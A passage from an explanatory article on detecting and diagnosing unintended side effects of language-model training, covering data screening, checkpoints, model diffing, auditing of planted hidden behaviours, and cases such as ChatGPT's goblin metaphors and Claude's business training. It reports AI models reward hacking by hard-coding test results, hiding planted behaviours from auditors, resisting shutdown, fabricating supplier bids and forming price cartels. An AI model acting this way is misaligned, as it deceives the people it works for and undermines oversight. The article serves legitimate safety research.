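| Reward hacking | 63 | −55.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does consistently. The sycophantic models nearly always confirmed the user's answer and added praise. Reward hacking took many forms, such as guessing the test cases or repeating a question to reach a required count. When two models of different sizes produced training answers for the same prompts, the KL divergence between their answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

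They also proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and rarer if they are less likely to show it. This is the same kind of relation as the covariance in the Price equation. But in most cases, the frequency of a fault differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so choosing between answers cannot explain most of the changes.

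As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no scoring or choice. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, so some of the improvement came from training on the model's own text rather than from consistency. Emergent misalignment fell in 80 per cent of runs, but by only 0.8 points on average. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 4.2 points when models trained on their most probable answer and by 7.8 when they trained on their own revisions. Choosing or revising answers seems to affect sycophancy, but the reason is unclear because scores and faults were only weakly related.

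These results do not refute the persona account, because each model had only one of the four faults. A direct test would follow all four in the same model. The results do show that a training method's effect depends on how stable a trait already is. In Llama models that had only been pretrained before the researchers added the fault, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average. In versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average change was −0.2 points.

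Consistency training also made the models help more with harmful requests, which none of the methods targeted. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of this behaviour, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Many of those runs also made the fault under study less common.

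## Finding side effects nobody was looking for

Consistency training made models more helpful with harmful requests, and Africa and Mani noticed this only because they had included a test for it. A standard evaluation scores a model's answers to questions written for a list of traits, so a change in an unlisted trait goes unnoticed. The questions can also miss changes in listed traits. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that test questions may be narrow or unlike real use, and that models may recognise them as tests.

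Ordinary-looking training data can have unexpected side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that data for teaching Claude Opus 4.7 business skills turned out to make it more dishonest after deployment. Developers can look for such effects in the data before training, in saved copies of the model during training, or in the finished model.

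### Reading the data

The simplest method is to read the training data and predict how it will change the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, collected thousands of small training sets with known side effects. Each set has about 150 prompts and responses, and training on it makes a model more likely to show at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

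Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read some of these sets and, for each one, choose a behaviour from the list of eight that it would bring out. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63 per cent of 168 trials. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because many sets brought out several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. On the same sets, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 per cent of the time.

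Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from answering that a set would make a model more likely to resist shutdown. This was true of about 67 per cent of the sets in the study, so someone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. If only the behaviour that each set was meant to bring out counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 57 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the researchers and 12.5 per cent by chance. The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each set and usually read only the ten examples shown by default.

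Developers screening real data do not have a list of eight behaviours to choose from. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to suggest four possible side effects for each dataset without a list, a second model judged that none matched the actual side effect for 19 per cent of the datasets. That is a fairly good result, since Ye and colleagues collected these datasets because their effects were surprising. But every dataset had a side effect, so the study does not show how often a model would give false warnings about harmless data.

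Predicting effects from data alone makes sense only if different models respond to the data in similar ways. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset, and 72 per cent of the datasets produced the intended behaviour in all five. The figure was 53 per cent for datasets whose effect all three AI auditors had failed to predict. Some datasets also did not produce the same effect when the researchers trained on them again.

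### Screening data through a model's activity

Training data can affect a model through patterns that no reader notices, as in subliminal learning. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity would reveal such patterns. They used training sets that, for example, increase a model's preference for pandas but contain no visible reference to pandas. A keyword search found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o when it read the data.

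Their method runs the untrained model on each training example and records the network's activity at the last token. It averages these records into one list of numbers for each layer, h<sub>data</sub>. The untrained model then answers test questions while software adds a multiple of that average to its activity a:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha\,h_{\text{data}}$$

If the model now names pandas more often, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect. On one GPU, the method took about 10 to 27 per cent as long as fine-tuning. The table compares the predictions with the results of fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. Each figure is the percentage of answers that named the favourite in question.

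| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The method greatly underestimated the change for Reagan, and it predicted a rise for New York when the figure fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over a range of values for α. If "best" means closest to the outcome of training, a developer could not have chosen that value before training the model.

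Persona vectors offer a more targeted screen. Runjin Chen and colleagues compared each training response y<sub>i</sub> with the response ŷ<sub>i</sub> that the untrained model would have given to the same prompt x<sub>i</sub>:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

h is the network's average activity over a response, and v is the vector for a trait such as sycophancy. A positive result means the training responses lie further in the direction of sycophancy than the model's own, so training on them will probably make it more sycophantic. Developers can also use the individual terms to find and remove the worst examples. But they need a separate vector for each trait, so the screen cannot reveal a trait that nobody has named.

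Preference data require a different analysis, because what matters is how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones. A developer can score both answers in each pair on several traits and fit the model

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \beta_j\,[s_j(A) - s_j(B)]\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where s<sub>j</sub> is the score for trait j. Each β estimates how much a trait adds to an answer's chance of being preferred when the other listed traits stay the same, much as a selection gradient does in the breeder's equation. Suppose that praise scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, and that its β is 0.4. Of two answers that differ only in praise, contractors would then prefer the one with praise about 60 per cent of the time.

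A language model can extend the list by reading some of the pairs and suggesting what the preferred answers have in common. These suggestions can then be tested by running the fit on other pairs. The estimate for praise will still be misleading if praise tends to occur with an unlisted quality that the contractors like.

### Scoring checkpoints

During training, developers can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and measure chosen traits in each one. This can reveal changes that the finished model no longer shows. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a model's preference for an animal could jump partway through training and then fade or reverse.

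Scoring checkpoints during training can also reveal a side effect early. In another experiment, Yanagisawa and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths solutions that its teacher had written in French, then asked it questions in English. The share of its answers in French rose from 5.5 per cent to over 90 per cent within the first 100 steps. Monitoring the training loss cannot replace scoring the trait. When they stopped runs on biased maths solutions because the loss on held-out examples had levelled off, the models had already acquired the animal preferences.

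The work needed to track traits across checkpoints depends on how many answers each score requires. Yanagisawa and colleagues could measure an animal preference quickly, because they needed only the probability of the first word of an answer to each of 50 questions. For most traits, the model has to write whole answers and a judge has to read them. If each score uses 100 answers, as in the experiments of Hahm and colleagues, tracking 14 traits over 20 checkpoints takes 28,000 answers and as many judgements. Even then, if a behaviour occurs in 10 per cent of answers, its measured rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a rise to 13 per cent could easily be chance.

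Checkpoint scores cover only traits that someone has written questions and a scoring rule for. The Price equation has the same limitation, since it needs a score for the trait whose change it accounts for. But if users complain about an unexpected habit months later, developers who saved the checkpoints can write a test for it and find out when in training it began.

### Comparing two models' answers

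A language model can compare another model's answers from before and after training and suggest what has changed, so nobody has to list traits in advance. Some of the differences it suggests may not be real, so in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) test each one on fresh answers.

The method first sorts a large bank of prompts into groups by subject. Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference in plain English, for example that one model reasons step by step while the other wanders off the subject. A second language model then reads this description and the models' answers to other prompts from the group, without being told which model wrote which answer. It scores each answer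 from 0 to 100 according to which model the description fits better.

If the description is useful, the two models' answers should get different scores. Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that the scores correctly order a randomly chosen answer from each model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They keep the descriptions that pass a statistical test, and another language model summarises the recurring themes.

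To check the method, the researchers gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one confirmed description matched the persona, even though the prompts were about other subjects. On average, 65 per cent of the groups produced a matching description.

They then applied the method to three models that they or other researchers had changed. The first was a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written. They had directly edited the second model's parameters to change ten facts. The third had been fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences over three runs. Persona contains statements about personality and values, BOLD contains text openings that could elicit stereotypes, and TruthfulQA contains questions about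 common misconceptions.

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model stayed on topic and reasoned step by step, as expected from its training. It also rejected harmful ideas more consistently and more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these habits from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with human feedback. But before distillation, the model seems to have been only a text predictor, so training it on almost any chatbot's answers might have had a similar effect.

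After ten facts were edited, the model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the changes had probably spread beyond the intended facts. The model also endorsed dominance and deception more often. A standard yes-or-no test using the Persona statements had shown almost no change, and few developers would have thought to test for sudden references to Albania.

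The model trained to forget Harry Potter showed no confirmed change on the Persona statements, but on BOLD it more often left blanks or got facts about people wrong. The effect was mild (highest AUC 0.644). Someone who used only the Persona statements would have missed it, so the results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The method may also miss rare failures because it is based on typical answers.

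Each description cost about $0.09 to produce and test, or roughly $18 for the 200 descriptions for one model. Interpreting them takes more work, because a description often combines several differences and can pass the test even if only one of them is real. Pope and colleagues therefore treat a confirmed description as a sign that the models differ, without assuming that every part of it is true.

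### Comparing internal features

Researchers can also look for changes inside the network, which is called model diffing. One tool is a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reads the activity of both models on the same text. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the calculation as

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,[a_{\text{original}};\, a_{\text{tuned}}] + b\big)$$

where the brackets join the two models' activities into one list, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f gives the strength of each feature. Another matrix reconstructs both activities from f, and training lowers the loss

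$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where a is the joined list and â its reconstruction. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive at any moment. Researchers then look for features that matter much more for reconstructing one model than the other. For a small model whose activity at one layer is a list of 960 numbers, the crosscoder reads 1,920 numbers and sorts them into 30,720 features.

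*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) says that published uses have mostly compared a model before and after fine-tuning, and calls those uses effective. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes from fine-tuning.

To see why, suppose that one number in the network's activity is 10 in the original model and 10.1 in the tuned one. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as 10.05 makes a squared error of only 0.005, while the squares of the two numbers add up to about 202. Using a feature for the change would therefore reduce its error very little. A differential sparse autoencoder takes only a<sub>tuned</sub> − a<sub>original</sub> as input, which here is 0.1, so if it ignored the change, it would reconstruct nothing.

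Researchers can compare features without choosing questions that bring out a behaviour, but the input text still has to activate the relevant features. They also have to work out what each feature represents and whether it affects the model's answers. These comparisons have helped explain emergent misalignment, where researchers already knew that behaviour had changed and were looking for the cause.

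### Searching for planted behaviours

To test how well such tools work, researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor discovers it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that showed a behaviour or on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour, producing 56 models in all.

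The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess matched. Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The best tool had a helper model write many varied openings of plain text, with no chat format, for the audited model to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Giving the auditor the option of plain text without the helper made almost no difference, mainly because the auditor rarely used it. In another successful method, the audited model wrote the user's side of the conversation. The model trained to praise Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor a clue.

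Tools for inspecting the network helped less. With models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, adding one of these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. Sparse autoencoders were useful in some cases, such as one such model that was biased against AI regulation, where they raised the auditor's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 runs. But the auditor often failed to use what the tools showed. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and did not test for cheating.

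Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor's success rate differed most between types of model. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, but in only 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained on example conversations and then with a method that also penalised confessions. A tool that works well on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another.

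Real side effects might be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than those that arise gradually, and the auditor also knew there was something to find. But real side effects might be easier to find in other ways. A byproduct of ordinary training has usually not been trained to stay hidden, and developers can compare their model with its earlier version. The auditor's tools did not make this comparison.

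### Many hypotheses and one judge

An automated search tests so many possible differences that some will appear real by chance. If 200 descriptions were all false and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing its test, about 10 would pass. Testing descriptions on fresh answers stops them from passing just because they fit quirks of the answers that suggested them, but false descriptions can still pass by chance.

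Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real difference. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The procedure then accepts the k descriptions with the smallest p-values. Pope and colleagues set q, the permitted share of false findings, at 0.05. Suppose five descriptions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three. It rejects the fourth, although 0.045 would pass an ordinary 5 per cent test.

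Developers who try several prompt banks, judges and checkpoints need to count all the tests, including those that found nothing, and consider how large each effect is. The differences that Pope and colleagues confirmed on BOLD for the model trained to forget Harry Potter had an average AUC of 0.588, so the judge put a pair of answers in the right order only about 59 per cent of the time.

These corrections do not address bias in the judge. A judge model that flatters its own users may label flattery as ordinary politeness and never list it as a difference. Pope and colleagues' blind test protects against invented differences, because the judge has to tell the two models' answers apart, but it cannot find a difference that nobody proposed. It may also confirm a misleading description, since a judge could sort flattering answers correctly under the label "more supportive".

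Using judges from different developers helps, as does checking some of their decisions against human judgments. Hahm and colleagues had two other models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, rejudge the answers from their main experiment and got consistent results. Such agreement is reassuring, but models trained on similar text may still share a bias.

### Neutral training as a baseline

A real difference between a model before and after training may have nothing to do with the suspected cause. When Yanagisawa and colleagues trained models on text from unbiased teachers, the models' preferences for animals barely changed on average, but individual preferences rose, fell or briefly spiked.

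Preferences that were more probable at the start fluctuated more during training, with a correlation of 0.87 for number sequences and 0.83 for maths solutions. For the maths solutions, each extra 10 points of initial probability went with a standard deviation about 0.74 points higher. The models were small and the traits were only animal preferences, so the size of these fluctuations may not carry over to flattery or dishonesty.

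To allow for drift, developers can train a second copy of the model on neutral data, with the same settings and the same number of examples. Writing T for the level of a trait, they would estimate the effect of the suspect data as

$$(T_{\text{suspect}} - T_{\text{original}}) - (T_{\text{neutral}} - T_{\text{original}}) = T_{\text{suspect}} - T_{\text{neutral}}$$

The neutral run is the right baseline because the original model's level cancels out. Drift varies between runs, so one neutral run may not be enough. If drift has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

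The New York result of Wang and colleagues shows how much the baseline can matter. After training on data meant to increase the model's preference for New York, the share of answers naming the city fell from 75.8 to 3.4 per cent, so the data appeared to reduce the preference. But after training on neutral data, the share fell to 0.8 per cent. Compared with the neutral run, the New York data raised the preference by 2.6 percentage points, and nearly all of the fall came from something common to both runs.

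Ye and colleagues' study may have a similar problem, because they counted a behaviour as a side effect if it became more common than in the original model. They suspect that so many of their sets increased resistance to shutdown because training made the model more likely to engage with questions it had previously answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. If so, neutral data might have had the same effect. Pope and colleagues also compared each changed model with its original, so fine-tuning in general could have caused some of the errors they found after the Harry Potter training.

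### Effects that appear only after later training

Even a careful comparison can miss a coupling between two behaviours. Models trained on Hahm and colleagues' documents did not show the second behaviour until something brought out the first. Before that point, an ordinary audit would not have detected the second behaviour, no matter how many questions tested for it.

Developers can look for couplings by fine-tuning copies of a model in the ways customers are likely to, then comparing each copy with a neutral run. Hahm and colleagues suggest that prompting for a behaviour, instead of fine-tuning for it, could be a test that takes less compute. Developers could also add the vector for an ordinary behaviour to the network's activity and watch for unexpected changes, although this worked only at certain layers and strengths.

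All of these tests require developers to guess which first behaviour to try. The couplings in these experiments were so specific that trying a similar behaviour rarely revealed them. Searching the training documents for pairs of behaviours would not find every coupling, because couplings can form chains across documents.

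## Testing whether a trait was rewarded or came along

Once developers know that training changed a trait, they can run experiments to find out why. They can edit the trait in a finished answer and rescore the answer. They can retrain the model after breaking the link between the trait and success, or after removing the suspected reward or data. They can also block the trait during training and see whether the model does worse on the objective.

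### What each test can show

In an *editing test*, developers take an answer a, write a second version a′ that lacks the trait but is otherwise the same, and compare the rewards:

$$\Delta r = r(x, a) - r(x, a')$$

If the difference is positive on average over many answers, the reward function favours the trait itself. The test takes little compute because it needs no training. It works like Andersson's widowbird experiment, in which gluing on feathers lengthened a male's tail without making him healthier.

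Changing one trait without changing others is hard. Deleting a compliment also shortens the answer, so a reward model that favours long answers would appear to favour compliments. Developers can avoid this by replacing the compliment with a neutral sentence of the same length. In tasks with many steps, such as a negotiation, changing one message alters everything that follows, so developers have to rerun the task from that point.

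If the edit doesn't change the reward, the reward function does not score the trait directly. The trait could still have helped the model reach a good answer, as a habit of checking its work might.

In a *decorrelation test*, developers retrain the model so that answers with the trait are no more likely to be good than answers without it. Soubki and colleagues did this by varying how often users' suggestions were right. Developers who cannot control the prompts in this way can weight the model's sampled answers instead. If s records whether an answer has the trait and c whether it is correct, the weight is

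$$w(s, c) = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s, c)}$$

which gives rare combinations more influence. In the invented group of eight answers used earlier to explain GRPO, two of the three correct answers praised the user, but only one of the five wrong ones did. The formula gives each correct answer with praise a weight of 0.56 and the wrong answer with praise a weight of 1.88. The weighted advantages of the praising answers then add up to zero instead of +1.81, so correctness no longer favours praise.

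The weights have to make the trait independent of correctness, not of the whole reward. If a reward model gave a bonus for praise, making praise independent of the whole reward would cancel that bonus too, and praise would stop becoming more common whether it had been rewarded directly or had come along with correctness.

If a trait keeps growing after it has been properly decorrelated from correct answers, it is probably rewarded directly, although shared parameters can also spread a byproduct that never appears in the sampled answers. If the trait stops growing, it either accompanied correct answers or helped to produce them.

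A *removal test* is a second training run that leaves out the suspected reward or data and keeps everything else the same. If the trait does not appear, the missing part was necessary for it. This does not show whether the trait was rewarded or was a byproduct, because removing a reward also removes its byproducts. If the trait appears anyway, it has another source, perhaps an earlier training stage.

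A *blocking test* prevents the trait from developing and measures how well the model does on the objective without it. If the model does just as well, the trait was probably a byproduct, though it could still have helped in the original run if the blocked model found another way to earn the same reward. If the model does worse, the trait may have been useful, or the block may have damaged something else.

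The table shows what developers should expect if each test works cleanly.

| Test | Reward function scores the trait | Trait helps the model earn reward | Trait is a byproduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | reward changes | no change | no change |
| Decorrelation | trait keeps growing | growth stops | growth stops |
| Removal | growth stops | growth stops | growth stops |
| Blocking | objective suffers | objective suffers | no loss |

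No single test separates all three cases, but an editing test and a blocking test together can.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found out why its models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 but did not find it especially alarming. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

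Creature words were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions each as other ChatGPT responses.

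Some of this concentration could come from the prompt or from the interests of people who choose a nerdy assistant, rather than from training. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

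Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But the models produced these outputs naturally, so those with goblins may have differed from those without in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. The reward might have favoured the playfulness, which would make the goblins a byproduct even in the Nerdy condition, like the colour of the small balls in Sober's toy.

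Developers could settle this by editing an answer and comparing the scores. Suppose the answer refers to "a goblin in your code". They could replace the phrase with "a fault in your code" in one copy and "a leaky tap in your code" in another. If both changes lowered the score, the reward favoured creatures in particular. If only the "fault" version scored lower, the reward favoured playful metaphors of any kind.

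OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. This explanation is more likely because a creature metaphor is itself an example of the playful language that the reward was meant to encourage, so a reward model that favours such language would probably give the metaphor some reward. The 76.2 per cent figure is weaker support than it sounds, since it is the share of datasets with any increase, however small.

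### The same word without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But as training continued, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt. The habit looks like a byproduct in those answers, because the reward did not score them and so could not have favoured goblins there.

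Shared parameters would explain why the proportions matched. Adding 1.1 to the raw score (logit) of a rare word roughly triples its probability, whether that starts at 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. If training under the Nerdy prompt changed parameters that affect the word everywhere, the word would become three times as common both with and without the prompt, though it would still be much rarer without it.

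A different reward might also have encouraged creature words outside the Nerdy condition. OpenAI says the Nerdy reward "stood out immediately" in its comparison, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Developers often train a new model on an earlier model's responses, which can then strengthen the habit. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It describes a loop in which reinforcement learning makes a verbal tic more common, the model's responses become training data, and training on them makes the tic more common still.

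This loop also changes the explanation of the habit. The word "goblin" spread outside the Nerdy condition as a byproduct of reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning then rewards it directly. When a training response contains "goblin", the model scores better if it makes the word more probable at that point.

Suppose that reinforcement learning doubles how often a model uses a particular word, and that each new model starts at the rate its predecessor reached. After three models, the word is eight times as common. If each model started at the original rate instead, the word would never become more than twice as common.

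GPT-5.5 fits this account. It launched without the Nerdy personality but used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI's published evidence does not include a complete version of any of the four tests. Its comparison of rewards is close to an editing test but uses unedited outputs. OpenAI reports no decorrelation or blocking experiment. It did remove the reward and filter creature words out of its training data, which could provide a removal test, but it gives no figures for a model trained after those changes.

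The drop in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4 Thinking is not a removal test either, because OpenAI attributes it to retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which took the prompt away from users but did not change the trained model. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention the creatures. The underlying habit was still there, so the company also published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

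### Business training and dishonesty in Claude

Removing training to test whether it caused a trait can also remove useful skills that the training taught. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

The effects appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. The company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models, and showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in recent Claude models.

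Opus 4.8 also made less money than Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that at maximum effort, the setting that lets the model reason longest, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. At high effort, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. Anthropic attributes the worse results to Opus 4.8 falling for scams more easily and negotiating worse deals with other agents.

Opus 4.8 did 73 per cent worse than Opus 4.7 at one setting and 27 per cent worse at the other. Extra reasoning helped Opus 4.7 but apparently hurt Opus 4.8. Removing the business training would not obviously cause that, so some of the gap may come from chance or from other differences between the models.

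Honesty improved outside the simulation too. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to fail to mention flaws in its own code. In a test that required tracing a value through deliberately misleading code, Opus 4.7 took shortcuts and answered wrongly 25 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.8 made no such mistakes.

The removed training probably doesn't explain all of these improvements, because Opus 4.8 was a new version with other changes, and some of the improvements seem unrelated to business. On tests of factual knowledge, for example, it gave fewer wrong answers than the other Claude models that Anthropic tested, mainly because it declined to answer when unsure, which less practice at negotiating is unlikely to have taught it.

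Andon Labs had also seen deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Either those models had similar training, or something else can also produce the behaviour. Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect alignment. Results from that monitoring could support its diagnosis better than a comparison of two releases. The clearest evidence would come from training several pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the business training.

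The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the removal also made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Opus 4.8 is somewhat worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting these attacks, and Mowshowitz argues that a model with less practice against hostile agents will be easier to trick. Anthropic reports that its external safeguards close the gap in practice, but *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company did too little about the weaker results when the model operates a computer.

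Mowshowitz's explanation is plausible, but he was surprised that Opus 4.8 seemed safe when using a browser and much less safe when using a whole computer. Losing a general skill at resisting manipulation should have made it less safe in both cases. As with honesty, only a comparison that changed the suspected cause and nothing else could confirm it.

### Did dishonesty earn reward?

Even a perfect removal test would not show whether the business training rewarded dishonesty. If the reward depended on profit, lying could have earned reward directly, because a model that invents a competing offer may get a lower price from a supplier. Or the training might have rewarded tough bargaining and suspicion of others, and the model might have also become dishonest because text from its earlier training linked all three traits in the same sort of character.

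Anthropic's results do not distinguish between these possibilities. Opus 4.8 made less money without the dishonesty, as one would expect if lying had been profitable. But it also lost money to scammers, as an honest model would if it had not learned to recognise them.

Developers could run a blocking test, in which they keep the business training but stop any negotiation where the model lies and have it write a truthful message instead. If profits recovered to the level of Opus 4.7, the dishonesty was unnecessary. If they stayed low, lying had probably been part of how the model succeeded. Developers would also need an editing test, in which they replace single lies with truthful messages and rerun each negotiation from that point.

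Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on training to improve the model's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the later model Claude Opus 5 had set a record on Vending-Bench while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. High profits and dishonesty had appeared together again, which makes it more likely that dishonesty raises profits in the simulation. However, Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in too many ways for the comparison to show that one caused the other.

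### Blocking a grammatical pattern

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a blocking test on BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads, the parts of the network that control how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others, come to specialise in grammatical relations. When BERT has to predict "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may focus on the verb "builds" and another on the adjective "ugly".

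The pattern looks useful, and researchers had already found that deleting heads that show it from a finished model does more damage than deleting others. Chen and colleagues thought this was weak evidence, because a finished model's parts depend on one another, and removing one can cause harm even if the model could have learned equally well without it. The pattern might be what Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel, a byproduct that the rest of the network had come to depend on.

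The pattern appeared suddenly, at about the same point in each of three training runs, as the loss fell steeply. The ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones improved soon afterwards. This order suggested that the pattern helped, but both changes could have had a common cause.

The researchers then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words:

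$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The first part is BERT's ordinary loss. D(x<sub>i</sub>) is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word x<sub>i</sub>, and γ is the strongest attention between x<sub>i</sub> and one of those words. A positive λ suppresses the pattern, and a negative one promotes it.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the pattern throughout training, the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities and ended with a worse loss, so the pattern was probably not a byproduct. Comparing ordinary runs with different random seeds could have suggested the opposite, because models with more of the pattern were not more capable.

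Promoting the pattern throughout training helped at first but led to worse results later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a while, even after the model had acquired the pattern. This advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Suppressing the pattern for too long did lasting damage to the model.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. Models without the pattern showed a separate early improvement at around 6,000 steps, which suggests that they had found another useful strategy. The grammatical pattern seems to hold that strategy back if the pattern develops first. A trait can therefore be necessary for good final performance and still slow the learning of something else. The result of a blocking test can also depend on when the block starts and stops.

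The penalty may also have done more than block the pattern. Grammatically related words often carry information about each other's meaning, and weakening the attention between them makes that information harder to use. A useful control would be to penalise attention between randomly chosen pairs of words by a similar amount. If that did little harm, the damage would have come from losing the grammatical links in particular.

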